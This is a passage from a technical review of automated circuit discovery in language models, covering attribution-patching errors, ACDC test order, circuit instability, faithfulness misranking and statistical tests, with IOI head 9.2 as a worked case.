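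Head 4.11, a Previous Token Head in the manual IOI circuit, is the clearest case of a component lost to a gradient error. Exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but the gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. A search that kept the top 26 heads by gradient estimate, the number in the manual circuit, would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

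Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons, the curvature from these two sources was almost uncorrelated. This is consistent with the success of recomputing attention in AtP\*, because a query feeds directly into a softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after the softmax.

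More accurate scores usually produced better circuits too. In five of six combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark, the five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on performance (CPR) and closeness to the model (CMD). The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B. Accurate scores for single edges do not guarantee that the selected edges work well together.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

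Using more prompts helps with errors that vary randomly from one prompt to the next, but many gradient errors recur. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the gradient error in a small test on GPT-2. Components with gradient errors on one set of prompts tended to have similar errors on another.

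Because these errors recur across prompts, the estimates can be corrected. Some effects are measured exactly on a few prompts, and each component's average error there is added to its average estimate on new prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models on factual prompts, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages. If a search repeatedly leaves out the same head, the cause may therefore be a recurring error rather than a lack of importance.

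### The order in which ACDC tests edges

ACDC measures effects by patching, so it avoids gradient errors, but its results still depend on test order. On an induction task, in which a two-layer model had to continue repeated text, Conmy and colleagues saw ACDC find better circuits when it tested lower-numbered heads first instead of last. O'Neill and Bui also report that the choice between reverse, random and numerical order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

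The order in which ACDC tests edges can matter even when the edges are not redundant. For example, two edges might each add 0.5 to Mary's logit in the three-word vocabulary from earlier, where the logits are 3 for Mary, 0 for John and 3 for the other word. Removing the first edge produces a KL divergence of 0.031, which is below the threshold of 0.0575, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second as well raises the divergence to 0.119. This increase of 0.088 is above the threshold, so ACDC keeps the second edge, even though both edges contribute equally and independently. At a threshold of 0.00398, it would keep both.

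### Different prompts and settings, different circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change when the data change. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also used paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average index on IOI.

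| Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With default settings, the GPT-2 circuit had 20 edges. Two 20-edge circuits with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges, and each has four that the other lacks. Resampling alone may not explain the differences between the columns. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of resampled prompts but only 15% of prompts from the new datasets, so the conditions evidently differed in other ways.

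A high index can also be trivial. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement had an index of 1.00, but the default circuit for that task had only one edge.

Changing the settings sometimes had a larger effect. The next table compares IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with the median circuit across settings, which was identical to the 20-edge default circuit. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices that Méloux and colleagues report. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

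| Setting | Edges | Shared with the default circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs (default) | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Default, but with the median score across prompts | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Gradient at the clean and corrupted prompts only | 19 | 16 | 0.11 |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

The five-edge circuit shares only one edge with the default circuit, but the two disagree with the model at about the same rate. Circuit error is therefore no reason to prefer one over the other.

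Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to the scores on individual prompts. They measured every edge's effect on IOI in GPT-2 small by exact patching, and the standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean. Some of this variation may be real, since the model can use different routes for different prompts. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

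Averaging reduces this noise but leaves edges near the cut-off uncertain. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10 and an edge's score has a true mean and standard deviation of 0.11. Averaged over 100 prompts, the score has a standard error of 0.011, so it falls below the cut-off in about 18% of samples. An edge with a mean and standard deviation of 0.20 is five standard errors above the cut-off and almost never falls below it. This sampling noise is also why Nikankin and colleagues resampled prompts to check the signs of edges.

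### Which components stay in the circuit

Méloux and colleagues do not report which edges recur in the IOI circuits. They suggest that the circuits may share a stable core of edges while the peripheral edges vary. Their index would not show this because it counts all edges equally.

Studies of other tasks suggest that whole components are more stable than edges or neurons. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits from two random draws of examples in Gemma-2-2B. The Jaccard index was 0.86 for nodes and 0.77 for edges on one task, and 0.62 and 0.58 on a sycophancy task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a search with five random seeds on the protein model ESM-3. Of the components that appeared in at least one of the five circuits, 149 of 180 attention heads and 45 of 47 MLPs appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

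For IOI, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports highly consistent circuits in Llama-3.2-1B across five seeds. This is the same model in which resampling the prompts gave an index of only 0.39. The two results can both hold, because the seeds changed only the starting values of the masks and the method selects components instead of edges.

One remedy, used in *Certified Circuits* (2026), is to repeat the search under 1,000 random deletions and keep a component only if it appears often enough. On image classification, circuits from separate runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. This removes components that appear by chance, but it would not recover one whose score is consistently too low, as head 4.11's is when computed from the gradient.

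### Checking a disputed component

Researchers should check an added or omitted component by exact patching and by repeating the search before trying to explain it. Patching all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes more than three million runs, but patching 20 disputed edges takes only 2,000. The exact test should use the same corrupted prompts and metric as the search, because changing either would change what is measured. The repeated searches should vary the prompts and, depending on the method, the random seed or the order of the tests.

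Researchers also need to check components that the search did not rank highly. Kramár and colleagues note that exact patching of the top-ranked candidates removes false positives but cannot find components that the ranking missed. They therefore patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to estimate an upper limit on the effect of any missed component. This works best when the components' effects roughly add up, and the effects of redundant components do not.

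Correct scores for single edges can still produce a poor circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that methods that rank edges independently may select edges that do not connect. Even an important edge does nothing if the circuit lacks the path leading to it. On their copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

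Even when repeated runs agree on a circuit, other circuits may also work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised a search for reusing edges from an earlier result, and found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each subgraph chose the correct name on every IOI prompt. But removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other subgraph's edges remained. So neither subgraph seems to work as an independent backup for the other when the rest of the model is left in place.

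Exact patching of one edge at a time also misses redundancy, because it gives both inputs to an OR gate a score of zero, no matter how many times researchers repeat it.

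## How to test whether a disagreement is a gap or an artifact

Exact patching and repeated runs can confirm that a disputed component has an effect, but they don't show whether the manual circuit should include it. The component may fill a gap, or it may help only under one kind of ablation or affect something other than the behaviour the manual study set out to explain.

### Adding or removing the component

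The most direct way to test an added component is to put it into the manual circuit and see whether the circuit matches the model better. Researchers can also remove it from the automated circuit and see whether the match gets worse. They should use new prompts, preferably from templates that the search did not use, because a search can select components that matter only on the prompts it used.

The effect of adding a disputed head needs a comparison, because adding almost any component restores some of the model's activity. In Zhang and colleagues' study of IOI errors, even adding random components recovered some of the model's mistakes. A disputed head can be fairly compared with heads from nearby layers, at the same token positions, that are in neither circuit. If it helps no more than they do, its place in the automated circuit is probably an artifact.

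Testing components one at a time can mislead when their effects cancel. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván give a toy example. Node A performs a task perfectly, a second node always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The model adds the three outputs, so the two constants cancel. Removing either constant alone makes the answer wrong, so both look essential, but removing them together changes nothing. The circuit with all three nodes passes the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed, and so does the circuit with only A. So researchers should also add and remove disputed components in groups.

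Niels and Iván also point out that the completeness test only removes parts from the circuit. It never checks whether adding a component would improve the circuit, so a good completeness score does not rule out a gap.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Even if adding a head makes the circuit more faithful, it may not bring the circuit closer to the model's mechanism. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a faithfulness score favours the worse of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they resampled everything outside the circuit and measured how often it gave the same answer as the model, except on the greater-than task, where they counted valid years. They called a pair misranked if KL divergence favoured the circuit that did worse on the second measure.

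The next table gives results for circuits that four automated methods found on the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym-completion tasks. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask for each edge. The loss is the average difference between the two circuits on the second measure, in percentage points, over the misranked pairs.

| Method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Loss | Pairs misranked, zero ablation | Loss |
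|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The losses under resampling are small, and with 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt. Some misranking is also expected because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, while the second measure only checks the answer. The results for zero ablation are more worrying, especially for Edge-SP. Switching metrics did not help much. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

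Misranking can affect a dispute over a single component. Geng and colleagues also altered published circuits by swapping some components for others outside the circuit, and found misranked pairs even when they swapped only one. On IOI, they compared the manual circuit with altered versions of the same size. KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of these comparisons under resampling and in 33.9% when they replaced activations with averages. Among that 33.9%, the average loss was 6.6 points.

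They attribute the problem to the ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components that remain, so a component can improve the score by working well with the replaced inputs, even if it contributes little in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs for which KL divergence made the same mistake on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside them. This reversed the ranking on both sets in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough.

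Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and looked for any that worked, so the experiment shows that replaced activations can cause misranking, but not that they are always the main cause. For a disputed component, it therefore helps to repeat the test with more than one kind of ablation and to check the circuit's answers as well as its KL divergence.

### Overlap does not guarantee faithfulness

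An automated circuit can also contain nearly all of the manual circuit's components and still fail. The smallest EAP circuit that Hanna and colleagues found with at least 90% of the manual IOI circuit's components had 0% faithfulness, and the corresponding circuit for greater-than had 51%. If a search finds the right heads but misses the necessary edges, a high overlap score is weak evidence that the circuit works.

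Overlap between circuits for different tasks has a similar weakness. Hanna and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with faithfulness across pairs of tasks (0.86 for component overlap), but it was informative mainly when it was very high or very low. The circuit for naming a category (such as "gems" for diamonds) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks.

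### Very different circuits that perform equally well

Faithfulness can't easily settle a dispute, because more than one small circuit can be faithful. Using a search that penalized reusing edges, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that performed equally well but shared few edges (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*). They then repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, which had about 930 edges each and chose the correct name on 99.6% of prompts on average. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit.

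These circuits are equally good only by a loose standard, because Chen and colleagues just required the right name to score higher than the wrong one. A stricter target leaves fewer possible circuits. On IOI, the lowest Jaccard index between any two circuits was 0.064 when they trained Edge Pruning only to give the right answer, and 0.340 when they trained it to match the model's full output distribution.

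A circuit can succeed at a task without explaining how the model does it. In one result, a three-edge circuit chose the correct name on 86.7% of prompts with everything else set to zero. Its edges run from the token embeddings to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. The result is surprising because head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which normally attends to the correct name and lowers its score.

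The missing inputs probably explain the result. Without any input to its queries and keys, head 10.7 should spread its attention evenly across the tokens. Because "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head would suppress "John" more. If this is right, the circuit gets the correct answer by a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

There are two replies to the claim that a task has many different circuits. First, circuits with different edges may still share a mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found on their copying task. Second, Hanna and colleagues argue that although many circuits can be faithful, a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

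Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as complete, but they only check that removing the whole circuit lowers accuracy to about chance. A circuit can pass this test but fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed, so these results do not refute Hanna and colleagues' argument.

### Knocking out likely substitutes

A component that seems to do nothing may have a substitute. Researchers can check this by removing the likely substitutes first and then measuring the disputed component again. A circuit must include such substitutes to pass the completeness test, and Niels and Iván regard this requirement as a design choice open to reasonable debate.

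Suppose researchers knock out a component's suspected substitutes and then remove the component itself. A large effect shows that the model can use the component, but not that it does so on ordinary prompts. Researchers should also remove comparison components after the same knockout, since a damaged model may be more sensitive to any further loss. A small effect is hard to interpret because they may have knocked out the wrong substitutes.

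### Testing a proposed role

Evidence that a component matters is more convincing if researchers can say what it does and test that directly. For an attention head, there are three things to check:

- **Where it attends.** Researchers can observe this in the intact model, which avoids the side effects of ablation. A head that supposedly copies the indirect object should attend to that name in different templates and name orders.
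- **What it writes.** Researchers can calculate which tokens the head's output raises or lowers, as Wang and colleagues did for the Name Movers.
- **Which later components use its output.** Path patching can test one proposed connection at a time, with a corrupted prompt that changes only the relevant information.

A head's attention pattern, its output, and path patching results are each not enough alone. A head can attend to a name without passing on anything useful, and it can write information that no later component uses. Path patching shows that a connection matters but not what information it carries, unless the two prompts differ in only one respect.

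If the head passes all three checks, the case for a gap is strong. Failing to find a role for the head is weaker evidence for an artifact. It may have different roles at different tokens, as head 1.4 does in the docstring circuit, or its role may involve information that the researchers did not think to vary.

### Searching a network with scrambled weights

An automated method might build a circuit that performs a task even from a network that cannot perform it. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model by shuffling the query, key and value weights in each layer along one dimension, along with the biases of each MLP. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves general properties such as the average size of the activations. They then ran the searches on the scrambled network, with the original model's output as the target.

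On the induction task, all the methods matched the original model much better when they searched the trained network than when they searched the scrambled one, so they were detecting something the model had learned. But subnetwork probing and the older pruning technique could also improve the match on the scrambled network when they replaced activations with zeros. Subnetwork probing could also do this to some extent when it used corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

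This control tests the method rather than the disputed component, because scrambling changes what every head does and there is no reason to expect a given head to play the same part in both networks. A method can do well on the control and still add an unimportant head if its threshold is too low, and even a method that does badly can find a real one. The control is most useful for deciding how much weight to give an added component before anyone has tested its role.

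### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five statistical tests for circuits. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score on any given prompt. The test allows the circuit to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
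- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the performance of the remaining model should be unrelated to that of the intact model. If the two still vary together across prompts, some relevant information remains outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge that does nothing.

The minimality test is the most useful for a disputed edge. It needs a set of useless edges for comparison, but nobody knows in advance which edges are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. They then remove the disputed edge from the original circuit and measure

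$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(C) - s(C \setminus \{e\})|\,\right]$$

where $s$ is the circuit's score on a prompt, such as the logit difference. They call the edge unnecessary if the data reject the hypothesis that its effect is larger than those of at least 90% of the random edges. With 10,000 comparisons, an edge that has a larger effect than 80% of them would still count as unnecessary.

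The table shows how the published circuits did. The two Tracr circuits come from models whose correct circuits are known.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Same score as the model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
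| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues' minimality result for the docstring circuit is unclear. They count the circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones. The induction circuit, which did best, came from Conmy and colleagues' search of a two-layer model.

The manual IOI circuit failed the independence test, which suggests that it omits something relevant, so some of the components that searches add may fill real gaps. It also failed the minimality test, which means that it contains unnecessary edges that a search may be right to omit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and about 50% of the greater-than edges with little effect on faithfulness. For IOI, they tested Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, which includes many edges that nobody had tested individually,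 so the unnecessary edges are not necessarily mistakes by Wang and colleagues.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. In all three tests, the starting assumption is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because the test lacks the power to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

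The damage from removing a circuit can be misleading, however. For IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues found that removing the circuit did more damage than replacing every edge in the model with its value on a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zeros as the replacement values. Researchers who remove a disputed component should therefore check that the damage does not depend on one choice of replacement.

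### Head 9.2 as a test case

Head 9.2 is a good candidate for these tests because we don't yet know whether it belongs in the IOI circuit or what it does. ACDC added it in the low-threshold run by Conmy and colleagues ($\tau = 0.00398$).

The first step is to confirm head 9.2's score with exact patching and repeat the search with different templates and testing orders. At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC tested the heads in each layer. Of the 608 edges found across the resulting circuits, 174 appeared in every circuit. A typical circuit had about 353 edges, so roughly half of its edges did not depend on the order. If 9.2 often disappears in such runs, the original result may reflect only the order of testing, although a redundant head could disappear for the same reason.

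If the head's score holds up, researchers can apply the other tests in turn:

| Test | Supports a gap | Supports an artifact | Supports a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 9.2 to the manual circuit | Logit difference and answers match the model better on new templates | It helps no more than comparison heads | KL divergence falls, but the match in logit difference does not improve |
| Remove 9.2 after knocking out likely substitutes | Its effect on the choice of name grows more than that of comparison heads | It still has no more effect than comparison heads | It matters only after the knockout |
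| Test its role | It carries information about the names to a later component that uses it | Its output has no consistent effect on later components | It raises the scores of both names equally |
| Search a scrambled network | ACDC cannot match the original model | ACDC matches the original model almost as well | No bearing |
| Apply the minimality test to its edges | They matter more than random edges when the score is logit difference | They matter no more than random edges under either metric | They matter only when the score is KL divergence |

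For the first test, the comparison heads could come from layers 8 to 10, which contain 23 other heads outside the manual circuit. If head 9.2 were no different from them, it would have a one in 24 chance of improving the circuit more than any of the others. Using only the seven comparison heads in layer 9 would raise that chance to one in eight.

The choice of substitutes depends on where head 9.2 is in the model. As with heads 9.0 and 9.7, removing any of the three Name Movers cannot change its output. If its effect grows after researchers remove all three, it may already have been performing a similar function, or its output may be affecting later components differently. To test its role, researchers could patch the paths from 9.2 to head 10.0, to the negative heads, and directly to the output.

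Conmy and colleagues do not report adding head 9.2 to the manual circuit, removing it after a knockout or testing a role for it. They report how well circuits from scrambled networks performed, but not which heads those circuits contained. Shi and colleagues applied the minimality test to the manual circuit, so their results do not cover 9.2.
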